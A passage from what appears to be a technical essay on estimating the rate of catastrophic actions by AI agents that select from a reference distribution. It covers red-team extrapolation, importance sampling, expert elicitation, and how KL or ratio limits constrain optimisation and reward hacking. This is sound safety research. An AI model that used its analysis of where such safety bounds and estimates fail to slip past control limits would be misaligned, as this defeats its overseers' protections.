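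The same line forecasts the average rate over all situations, which the owner needs for p. This average is about three in 100 million, and more than 95% of it comes from situations rarer than one in 1,000. A typical test of 1,000 situations would contain hardly any of these, so averaging the measured rates would usually give a far lower figure. This is a good reason to extrapolate, but it also means nearly all of p comes from situations the owner has never examined.

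The forecast is sensitive to the few points that determine the line. If the worst of the 1,000 situations had a probability of 10^−5.5 instead of 10^−6, the prediction for 100,000 situations would be one in 400. With 10^−6.5, it would be one in 20,000. These predictions differ by a factor of about 50, although the measurements differ by only a factor of ten. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

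The tests used up to 1,000 requests for dangerous information to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. They covered two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 family and their base models. The method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Its forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

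The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the bell-curve forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The Gumbel-tail method's tendency to overestimate is useful to a cautious owner, although she would still be falsely reassured in about a third of cases.

For most tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that a model produces one specific text or keyword, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. Angell and colleagues replace these proxies with importance-sampling estimates of how often the answers are harmful. They report that the same kind of extrapolation then predicts both average and worst-case harm for untested requests. Importance sampling provides the rates for single inputs, which extrapolation extends to inputs outside the test.

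Extrapolation fails when rare situations are dangerous for a different reason from common ones. If the ten worst situations in the test all involve ambiguous instructions, the line describes how danger grows with ambiguity. It cannot be used to predict a rarer fault with another cause, such as confusing two customers with nearly identical names. The forecast also assumes that the test situations come from the same mix as the later ones.

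### When the search misses a failure

When these methods miss a way for the catastrophe to happen, they tend to underestimate its rate, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the results often show no sign of the error. Yang and colleagues stress that even if all the weights in a sample look well behaved, they can't show that the altered model covers failures missing from that sample.

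*Relative squared error*, a common way of scoring these methods, can hide the problem. It divides the estimate by the true rate, subtracts 1 and squares the result. An estimate ten times too high scores 81, one ten times too low scores 0.81, and an estimate of zero scores 1. Yang and colleagues' estimates were worst for a token with a true rate of about one in 10 billion, and most of them were too low. By relative squared error, the same token showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling. They therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

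Underestimates are more common partly for a mathematical reason. An importance-sampling estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it can be more than 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time, or its average would be too high. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on p at 95% confidence, provided the judge raises no false alarms. If the estimate is one in 50,000, the owner can conclude that p is at least one in a million and that she has no budget. No similar rule limits how far the estimate can fall below the true rate. Importance sampling can therefore show that a source is too dangerous to select from, but a low estimate is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

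The owner could guard against failures the search missed by taking half of her draws from the unaltered model. Any kind of failure with a rate above 6/n would then turn up among n total draws with at least 95% probability. But to rule out a missed failure at a rate of one in 8 million, she would need 48 million draws, twice as many as direct sampling requires. The search therefore saves draws only if she trusts that it has found every important kind of failure.

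How far to trust a search depends on how accurate its past estimates have been, and so far researchers have tested searches mostly on small models and events that are easy to define. They had to use such events because checking an estimate requires measuring the true rate another way. Even that measurement can be imprecise. For an event with a rate of one in a billion, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases, which Parulekar and Liu note gives a standard error of 48%. In this work, researchers have studied larger models mainly through forecasts and artificial prompts.

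There is no shortcut, like summing token probabilities, for calculating the rate of irreversible data loss, so checking an estimate would require the direct sampling that these methods are meant to avoid. The owner could test a method on a more common event in the same system, such as deleting the wrong temporary file, and compare the estimate with a direct count. A large error would be a good reason to reject the method. A small error would show that the method finds the ways the system deletes the wrong temporary file, but the system may delete a customer's last copy of their data in other ways.

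## Rates from expert judgement

When a rate is too low to estimate by counting and too hard to simulate, the server owner can ask experts to estimate it. She may have to consult them anyway, because conservative Bayesian inference starts from a prior confidence, such as 90%, that someone has to supply. *Structured elicitation* is a family of procedures for getting such figures from experts in a form that other people can check.

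### Scoring experts on known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the best-known procedure, the *classical model*, in the 1980s. The analyst first writes a precise question, such as how many of the next billion decisions by operators like these would permanently destroy a customer's data. Each expert answers with three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.

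The experts then answer *seed questions* from the same field in the same way. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the true answers should fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. For N seed questions, let s(k) be the share of true answers in bin k and t(k) the share that should be there, and calculate

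T = 2N × Σ s(k) ln[s(k)/t(k)].

The *calibration score* is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. Roughly, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so there is a second score for *information*:

Σ t(k) ln[t(k)/r(k)], averaged over the seed questions.

Here r(k) is the fraction of the plausible range that bin k covers. The plausible range runs from the lowest to the highest value under consideration, with 10% added at each end. For rates, the analyst can measure this range on a logarithmic scale. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores.

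Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate p for the servers. For simplicity, their ranges on the seed questions are as wide as their ranges for p.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four bins | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Weight | 91% | 9% |
| 5th percentile for p | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion |
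| Median for p | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| 95th percentile for p | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

Expert B is much more precise, but half of the true answers fell outside her 90% ranges. The analyst takes a weighted average of the two distributions, which gives 33% confidence that p is at most one in 100 million, compared with 61% if both experts count equally. The median of the combined distribution is about one in 15 million with these weights and one in 215 million with equal weights. If the owner set her budget from the median, switching to equal weights would raise it from 4.0 bits to 7.8.

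The full method also sets a minimum calibration score and gives no weight to experts who score below it. The analyst chooses the minimum that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. In this example, that minimum might exclude Expert B.

Ten seed questions are too few to measure calibration precisely. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. The score also treats the seed questions as independent, which they often aren't. If all ten concern backup failures in the same bad year, one surprise can make a good expert miss all ten and look overconfident. In Calleo's simulations, the ordinary score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Calleo estimates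 that in three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions held as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

### Equal weights and discussion

The simplest alternative is to give every expert the same weight, which needs no seed questions. The analyst should still average the experts' distributions rather than their percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts with 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's and which both consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions leaves most of the probability in the two original ranges.

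Other methods, such as the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), let the experts discuss their estimates. In SHELF, they first practise on a toy problem and declare their interests and evidence. Each then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. The facilitator shows everyone the resulting distributions and asks the group to explain the differences. Finally, the group agrees on the distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. Because they are judging what this observer would believe, experts can agree without giving up their own opinions.

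In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts also make private estimates and then discuss them. But they then make a second private estimate, and the analyst combines those mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

Discussion can correct a misread question or bring out a fact that only one person knew. It can also let a confident speaker pull the whole group towards a wrong answer, and the resulting agreement may look like independent confirmation.

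### Which method works better

Most of the evidence compares performance weights with equal weights. Researchers can seldom check the experts' answers to the main question, so they calculate weights from some of the seed questions and test the combined distribution on the rest. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 professional studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

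Earlier results were less clear. Colson and Cooke describe a first analysis of 14 studies in which performance weights won only nine times. They also describe two analyses by another team, one that favoured performance weights and one that found no significant difference. All three analyses removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. Colson and Cooke argue that this is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises her weight just before the test on that question.

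*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises a different objection, which also applies to the newer results. Judging the methods by calibration times information favours performance weighting, which sets its weights by the same product. There is some evidence from another measure, how close each method's median is to the truth. Colson and Cooke report that, in an exhaustive re-splitting of older studies, the performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few thousand expert answers many times, so they are far weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

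Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill by randomly shuffling answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. The real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of 49 studies, when chance would produce two or three. So experts do differ in skill, at least on seed questions. About three quarters of the 530 experts would fail a calibration test at the 5% level.

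An owner setting a selection budget might still prefer equal weights. On seed questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weights did better overall because their ranges were narrower. But the owner cares most about the upper end of the range for p, and setting it too low is dangerous, while setting it too high only means she can use less selection. In the example with two experts, the 95th percentile of the combined distribution is about one in 100,000 with performance weights and one in 150,000 with equal weights, and neither leaves her any budget.

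There is much less evidence about discussion, partly because researchers can recalculate weights thousands of times but can't rerun a meeting. Williams, Wilson and Wilson compared SHELF with the classical model and equal weights in one elicitation, for a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. Researchers would need many such comparisons to know whether that holds in general.

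### Very small probabilities

An expert's record on seed questions is informative only if those questions resemble the one that matters. This is a serious problem for a rate of one in a million, because people can know such a rate only where they have counted millions of cases. They have done so for road deaths and lightning strikes, but a server engineer's guess about lightning is weak evidence of how well she judges backups. If the industry had good counts of rare data losses to use as seed questions, the owner could estimate the rate from those counts and would hardly need the experts.

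Checking predictions of single events is harder still. If an expert labels many events "one in a million", it would take hundreds of thousands of her predictions to find out whether they happen ten times as often as she predicts.

People also tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then overestimate its probability, as Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Their answers cluster on round numbers too. Someone who thinks in whole percentages can't give an answer between 0% and 1%, where every rate in the server example lies. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can introduce an error of up to a factor of 3.2, or 1.7 bits, even when the underlying judgement is correct.

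The form of the question can affect an estimate far more than rounding does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a clear example from research around a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It later gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to one in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to one in 30 million.

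The two answers about extinction differ by a factor of 750,000, or 19.5 bits. The second question both changed the format and added the examples, so we can't tell from the survey which change had the larger effect. We also can't tell which answer is better, since percentages may raise people's estimates just as lightning strikes lower them. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the risks. That is plausible, but even an effect much smaller than 19.5 bits could use up the whole budget.

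Skilled forecasters seem able to make fine distinctions among fairly small probabilities. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Jeffrey Friedman, who co-authored a study of forecasters, said that precision helped most with very small probabilities. But his example is the difference between 5% and 2%, and both are far larger than one in a million.

Morris suggests asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. The owner could also restate the question so that the answer is an ordinary number. In an industry of 5,000 companies that each make 10,000 decisions a year, a p of one in 100 million means one irreversible data loss every two years. An experienced engineer may have an informed opinion about whether that is too few. If she accepts one in 100 million but also believes the industry has five such losses a year, her two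 answers differ by a factor of ten, and the facilitator can ask her why.

### How far apart experts are

The 2022 tournament brought together 80 experts on such threats and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two medians differ by 1.2 bits for catastrophe and 2.6 bits for extinction.

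Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratios between their estimates were almost the same for both risks. Experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI and superforecasters gave 0.38%, a factor of about eight. For extinction from nuclear war, the figures were 0.55% and 0.074%, a factor of about seven. A selection budget depends on ratios, so estimates that look close in percentage points can differ by several bits.

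The spread between individuals was much larger. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* analyses the tournament's answers as risks per year. Among the nonzero answers, the geometric mean for extinction from AI was about one in 18,000, and the 5th percentile was 12 bits lower, at about one in 83 million.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Short-run results may not settle their disagreement either. Morris notes that the two groups often agreed about what would happen in the next few years while disagreeing strongly about the long-run risk, so the same outcome would surprise neither group.

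It is unclear which group to believe. The superforecasters had the better record, but on different kinds of questions. The experts knew the subject, but their group may have been skewed towards concern, since people who already worry about a risk are more likely to study it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The server owner would face a milder form of this bias if she hired backup specialists, who see the failures and rarely hear about the years when nothing went wrong.

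Engineers have dealt with such disagreements for decades. In NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of severe accident risks at five American nuclear plants, the NRC asked panels of experts for distributions on questions that neither data nor models could settle, and it weighted the experts equally. In the 1980s, two projects used expert panels to estimate earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Their mean estimates were far apart, although their medians were closer, and one expert's model of ground shaking accounted for much of the higher mean. The NRC and others later supported detailed guidance on running such panels so that the resulting distribution represents the range of views among informed specialists.

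Even on a well-chosen panel, experts differ greatly in skill. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. That ratio exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because the score falls extremely fast as errors accumulate. Still, it means that somebody on most panels was badly overconfident, and the owner would need seed questions to find out who.

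### Estimates of AI risk

Researchers have begun to use expert elicitation to estimate the risk of AI misuse. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop in which experts estimated how one probability in a risk model of cyber attacks varies with a language model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Their estimates form a curve that can be used to read off a rough probability for a future language model from its score. The paper calls this a preliminary demonstration and recommends trying it with more participants, longer discussion and more rounds.

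*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the idea to whole scenarios. It breaks a scenario into parameters, assigns each an indicator of what AI models can do, and has experts estimate the parameter at five levels of capability. The experts follow the IDEA protocol and give a best guess and a confidence interval for each estimate. Risk models often contain tens of parameters. With 20 parameters and two rounds, each expert would make 200 estimates, which helps explain why the rounds take place over a longer period and without everyone present at once.

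Experts still have to use judgement to estimate harm from a benchmark score. They have to estimate how much a criminal gains from a model that can solve a certain hacking exercise, and few people have seen enough such cases to know. The curve also stops being useful once models solve every task in the benchmark, because later models all get the same score even if they are more dangerous.

These are also not estimates of p, because they concern people who set out to do harm with a model's help. The server owner could still use the method by replacing the steps of an attack with the steps that lead to data loss.

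### Breaking the rate into links

*Decomposition* replaces one question about a tiny probability with several about larger ones. Suppose experts judge that an operator makes a wrong deletion once in 1,000 decisions, that colleagues fail to notice one in 100 of those in time, and that the last backup is then unusable once in 1,000 cases. Multiplying the three gives a p of one in 100 million. People have experience with probabilities in the range of these three, the analyst can find seed questions in that range, and the owner can measure the first and third herself.

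Errors may also partly cancel. Suppose each of three links has an error factor of 3, meaning its 95th percentile is three times its median. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the product has an error factor of 6.7, whereas an expert guessing p directly might easily be unsure by a factor of 100. If the same optimism affects every link, however, the error factor of the product is 27. A panel that sets each link at half its true value will put p eight times too low, which makes the budget three bits too large.

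The experts also have to judge each link assuming that the earlier ones have already failed. Otherwise they will miss the dependence between failures, which is also a problem in human reliability analysis.

The most serious weakness is that a chain covers only the routes somebody thought of. The total rate is the sum over all routes, and analyzing one route carefully gives no information about the others. If a faulty billing script can close an account and erase its backups in one step, that route involves none of the three links above.

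Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the general point. When an expert calculates a probability, the result is really the probability on the assumption that the argument is watertight. Allowing for a flaw gives

p = P(sound) × p(if sound) + P(flawed) × p(if flawed).

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 5% chance that the chain leaves out an important route, and that if it does, p is about one in a million. Her expected rate rises from one in 100 million to about one in 17 million, and the budget falls from 6.6 bits to 4.1. More work on the three links would hardly help, because the possible missing route would still limit the budget to 4.3 bits even if the experts could prove that this chain never happens.

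Once the calculated rate is much smaller than the chance that the argument is wrong, the owner should spend her effort looking for missing routes. One way is to ask the experts to suppose the catastrophe has happened and explain how. Another is to have separate groups list routes independently. If their lists hardly overlap, the groups have probably missed many routes. The panel can then give "any other route" its own probability, as the newer EPRI method does for dependence that analysts have missed. That probability will be a guess, but leaving it out would treat it as zero.

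### Why judgement is hard to avoid

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, call the use of expert judgement alongside other data inevitable, and every other source of p also relies on judgement. Some of the multipliers in SPAR-H are judgements, an incident rate depends on which reactors or companies somebody chose to count together, and importance sampling depends on which kinds of failure a researcher thought of making more common.

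The judgement in these sources is easy to overlook because it appears as a choice of method, with no percentiles and no record of who disagreed. Elicitation at least records who made the judgement and gives a range. An owner could ask three engineers which companies are similar enough to hers to pool records with, then calculate p for each answer. If the results differ by a factor of 20, most of the error in her estimate comes from that choice, and a longer record from one of the groups would not remove it.

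She can also easily test her experts on her own systems. Before the next quarter begins, each expert can give ranges for the number of wrong deletions, the share that colleagues will catch and the share of restores that will fail in a drill. She will have the true values by the end of the quarter. Good scores won't prove that an expert can judge a rate of one in 100 million, but an expert whose ranges miss most of these values shouldn't supply the 90%.

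## How uncertainty in the rate shrinks the selection budget

The selection budget, log2(d/p), falls by 3.3 bits each time the base harm rate p rises tenfold. In the server example, it is 6.6 bits if p is one in 100 million, 3.3 bits if p is one in 10 million, and zero if p is one in a million. If the owner's estimate of p is too low by a factor of 100, she may let the agent choose from the top 1% of what her operators would do, even though it should only imitate them.

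Most of the evidence on such rates is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, both in engineering and outside it. Ord and colleagues cite studies that found errors in 1.2% to 31% of hospital drug charts. They also report that journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but that the estimate from a statistical model is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

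The table starts from an estimated rate of one in 100 million, which allows a selection budget of 6.6 bits. It shows how much of that budget remains if the true rate is higher than the estimate by each factor.

| Evidence | What the factor compares | Factor | Bits left (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error rates | Lowest and highest rates for drug charts | 26 | 2 |
| Human error rates | Analysts' predictions for the same action at Halden | 10 to 100 | 3 to 0 |
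| Incident records | Retraction rates before and after the correction | 16 to 160 | 3 to 0 |
| Incident records | Two estimates of pandemic risk from one laboratory | over 3 million | 0 |
| Replays of real use | Predicted and measured rates, median error | 1.5 | 6 |
| Replays of real use | Predicted and measured rates, largest error | 21 | 2 |
| Importance sampling | Estimated and true rates, 95th-percentile error | 15 | 3 |
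| Extrapolation from the worst cases | Predicted and measured rates, average error | 50 | 1 |
| Expert judgement | Experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI | 8 | 4 |
| Expert judgement | The same question asked in two formats | 750,000 | 0 |

The factors for replays, importance sampling and extrapolation compare estimates with measured rates. The factors in the other rows compare estimates with each other, and the lower estimate may be right.

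The owner can't count on errors in the two directions to cancel. Suppose p is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in 10 million. The two budgets, 10 bits and 3.3 bits, average 6.6 bits. But if she allows 6.6 bits, the bound on the agent's catastrophe rate is one in 10 million in the good case and one in 100,000 in the bad case. These bounds average five times her tolerance.

### Mean or percentile

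If the owner is unsure of p, her probability that the next decision drawn from the reference distribution causes a catastrophe is the mean of p under her beliefs. Selection multiplies each possible rate by at most 1/q, so it also multiplies the mean by at most 1/q. An owner who wants to limit expected harm should therefore use this mean as p in the formula.

Analysts often assume that an uncertain rate is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the error factor is F, so that the 95th percentile is F times the median, then

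σ = ln(F)/1.645 and mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The table shows the budget when the median is one in 100 million.

| Error factor | Mean divided by median | Budget from the median | Budget from the mean | Budget from the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 6.6 bits | 6.3 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 10 | 2.7 | 6.6 bits | 5.2 bits | 3.3 bits |
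| 30 | 8.5 | 6.6 bits | 3.6 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 100 | 50 | 6.6 bits | 1.0 bit | none |

An owner who has to give her customers a guarantee needs an upper percentile of the rate instead of the mean. If she uses the 95th percentile, she can say with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is within her tolerance. But this doesn't limit how high the rate could be in the other 5% of cases. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) makes the same point about percentiles of an agent's results, and suggests also looking at the average beyond the percentile. For a lognormal rate, the average over the worst 5% of cases is about twice the 95th percentile if the error factor is 10, and about nine times the 95th percentile if it is 100.

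The 95th percentile isn't always more cautious than the mean. Once the error factor exceeds about 224, the mean of a lognormal rate is higher than its 95th percentile, because a small chance of a very high rate dominates the average. At an error factor of 1,000, the mean is nearly seven times the 95th percentile. An owner whose error factor is this large should check both the mean and the 95th percentile.

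The mean can also be too strict if the owner cares only about whether any catastrophe happens within a year. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's catastrophe rate is one in 1,000, and otherwise the rate is zero. The mean is one in 100,000, ten times her tolerance per decision. But the chance of any data loss in 10,000 decisions is 1%, which is what she accepts for a year. If the rate is one in 1,000, the agent would cause about ten losses over those decisions. The risk is within her limit if she would stop the agent after the first loss. But the mean is the right number if she would notice only at the end of the year and ten losses are ten times as bad as one.

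Some estimates are wrong by a fixed amount instead of a factor. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a model for monitoring AI risk, divides the allowed failure probability equally among three components of risk and all future steps, then subtracts the possible calibration error from each share. For a 1% allowance over 10,000 steps, each share is one in 3 million. If the predicted probabilities could be wrong by as much as one in 1,000, the subtraction gives a negative limit, and even a prediction of zero would not be low enough.

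### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Suppose one expert puts p at one in 10 million and another at one in a billion. The arithmetic mean is about one in 20 million, which allows 4.3 bits of selection. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two estimates, is one in 100 million and allows 6.6 bits.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean, usually applied to odds, which nearly equal probabilities when events are this rare. In some large comparisons on past forecasts, it scored better than the arithmetic mean. If all the experts update on the same evidence in the same way, it also gives the same answer whether you average before or after the update.

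Another advantage of the geometric mean is that one extreme answer affects it less. If 99 experts say one in 100 million and one says 1%, the arithmetic mean is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the owner's tolerance, while the geometric mean is about one in 87 million.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. If one expert gives an event a 1% probability and another gives it 10%, the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 3.2%, and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% follows from the rules of probability.

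*A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling* (2018) argues more generally that unless the combined probabilities are a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities, some set of bets will look fair under the combined probabilities even though every expert expects to lose money on that same set.

For example, suppose one engineer thinks faulty backups destroy data once in a million decisions and bad scripts once in 100 million, while another believes the reverse. Both put the total at about one in a million, so both would say there is no budget. The geometric mean of their estimates for each route is one in 10 million, which gives a total of one in 5 million and a budget of 2.3 bits. An insurer who used these averages would charge a fifth of what both engineers think cover against data loss should cost. The arithmetic mean keeps the total they agree on.

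The owner can use both averages for different purposes. If the experts are all making noisy estimates of the same rate, their geometric mean can be a good estimate of its median, but she still has to take the arithmetic mean over her remaining uncertainty. Suppose three experts say one in 10 million, one in 100 million and one in a billion, so that their geometric mean is one in 100 million. If she treats p as lognormal with that median and takes the experts' spread, a standard deviation of a factor of ten, as her own uncertainty, the mean is about 14 times the median. This reduces her budget from 6.6 bits to 2.8.

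She shouldn't skip that last step because of the evidence from past forecasts. That evidence comes from questions whose answers people could check, so it almost certainly doesn't cover rates near one in a million. The one extreme expert is a real problem, but giving him a weight of one in 100 means accepting a 1% chance that he is right. If she doesn't believe that, she should lower his weight and record why.

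### Doubt about the method

Even a careful mean assumes that the method behind it is sound. Suppose an analysis puts p at one in a billion, which allows 10 bits. The owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and that p would then be one in 100,000. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, her expected rate is

0.99 × 10^−9 + 0.01 × 10^−5 ≈ 10^−7.

This is about a hundred times the original estimate, and it reduces the budget to 3.3 bits.

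Ord and colleagues judge how likely an argument is to be flawed by separating its background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. An error in any of them can undermine the result. They consider a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake reasonable for each simple calculation, based on the rate of dosing errors in hospitals. They treat the retraction rate of papers as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are not retracted.

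Their main example is the safety of particle accelerators. One analysis found that the chance of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York producing a dangerous form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is over a million times the calculated risk.

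The argument relied on the Earth's survival without correcting for survivorship bias, and nobody noticed this flaw until the collider had been running for five years. A corrected analysis put the risk even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument doesn't mean that the danger is real.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of odds below 10^−40 for a black hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. When odds are that low, the chance that the reasoning is wrong matters far more than the exact number.

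Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is extremely low, doubt about the method should push it up rather than down, because almost any alternative is higher. The hardest number to supply is the rate if the analysis is wrong. The server owner could reasonably use the rate she would have believed without the analysis, such as the average for her industry.

A second analysis can reduce the doubt. Suppose it also gives a rate of one in a billion, has a 1% chance of being wrong, and fails independently of the first. The chance that both are wrong is then 1 in 10,000. The expected rate falls to about 2 in a billion, and the budget rises from 3.3 bits to 9. If instead there is a 0.5% chance that both are wrong for the same reason, for example because they use the same incomplete incident log, the budget rises only to 4.3 bits.

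### Combining sources that agree or disagree

The same problem arises when the owner combines ordinary estimates. Suppose two sources each give a median rate of one in 100 million with an error factor of 10. The budget calculated from the mean rate is 5.2 bits for either source alone. If their errors are independent, averaging the logarithms of the two estimates reduces the error factor to about 5 and raises the budget to 5.9 bits. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the budget is only 5.4 bits, and adding more sources with that correlation can't raise it above about 5.5.

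Before combining sources, the owner should check that they estimate the same rate. For example, if the agent selects from a model's actions, a low rate for her human operators can't offset a high rate measured in the model.

Sources that estimate the same rate may disagree. Suppose one estimates one in 100 million and another estimates one in a million, each with an error factor of 10. Averaging the logarithms gives one in 10 million with an error factor of 5, so the owner would seem more certain even though her sources disagree by a factor of 100. The mean of this combined estimate would give her a selection budget of 2.6 bits.

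If both error factors were correct and the errors independent, a disagreement at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time. More likely, one source is wrong or more uncertain than it appears. If the owner gives each source a 50% chance of being right, the expected rate is slightly above one in a million and she has no budget. Finding out why the sources disagree would help her more than a better formula for averaging them.

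She should also avoid computing several upper bounds and using the lowest. If three independent methods each give a bound that fails 5% of the time, the lowest of the three can fail up to 14% of the time.

### Why a better estimate hardly helps under a KL limit

All these calculations assume a ratio cap. If a developer limits KL divergence instead, even an accurate estimate of p is of little use. Let a be the probability that the selecting system causes a catastrophe, and let K be the limit on its KL divergence from the reference distribution, in nats. Dividing all actions into harmful and harmless ones gives

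a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − p)] ≤ K.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) derives this inequality as a step in proving Pinsker's inequality. With a limit of 1 nat, a can be as high as 9.5% if p is one in a million, 6.8% if p is one in 100 million, and 4.3% if p is one in a trillion. These maximums fall slowly because p appears only inside a logarithm. When p is far smaller than a, making p a hundred times smaller adds only 4.6 to ln(a/p), which is already above 11 in the first case.

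*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when a system is trained to maximise a reward whose errors have a heavy enough tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the original model, yet are no more useful than that model. Taking a rare action a fraction α of the time adds about α ln(α/p) nats of divergence, where p is the original model's probability of taking that action.

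Their experiments suggest that this is not yet a serious problem for the language reward models they examined, whose scores seemed to have light tails. The highest-reward text they found in a search was so improbable under the language model that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward very little. A KL limit can therefore prevent an action whose original probability is astronomically small, but it does little against an action with a probability of one in a million.

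Other limits lie between KL divergence and the ratio cap. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1 under the reference distribution, so it gives large ratios more weight. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use an inequality that gives

a ≤ p + √[χ² p(1 − p)].

Here the harm depends on the square root of p, so reducing p a hundredfold reduces the harm about tenfold. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies *Rényi divergences*, a family in which a higher power gives more weight to high ratios. As the power grows, a limit on the divergence approaches a cap on the ratio. Cohen and colleagues point out that limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence, even if the trusted people were imitated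 perfectly.

A quantilizer that picks from the top 37% has a ratio cap of 2.7 and a KL divergence of 1 nat. The table compares how much harm each kind of limit would allow if it were just loose enough to permit this quantilizer.

| Limit | Highest harm if p is 1 in a million | Highest harm if p is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 2.7 | 1 in 370,000 | 1 in 37 million |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1.7 | 0.13% | 0.013% |
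| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Total variation distance of 0.63 | 63% | 63% |

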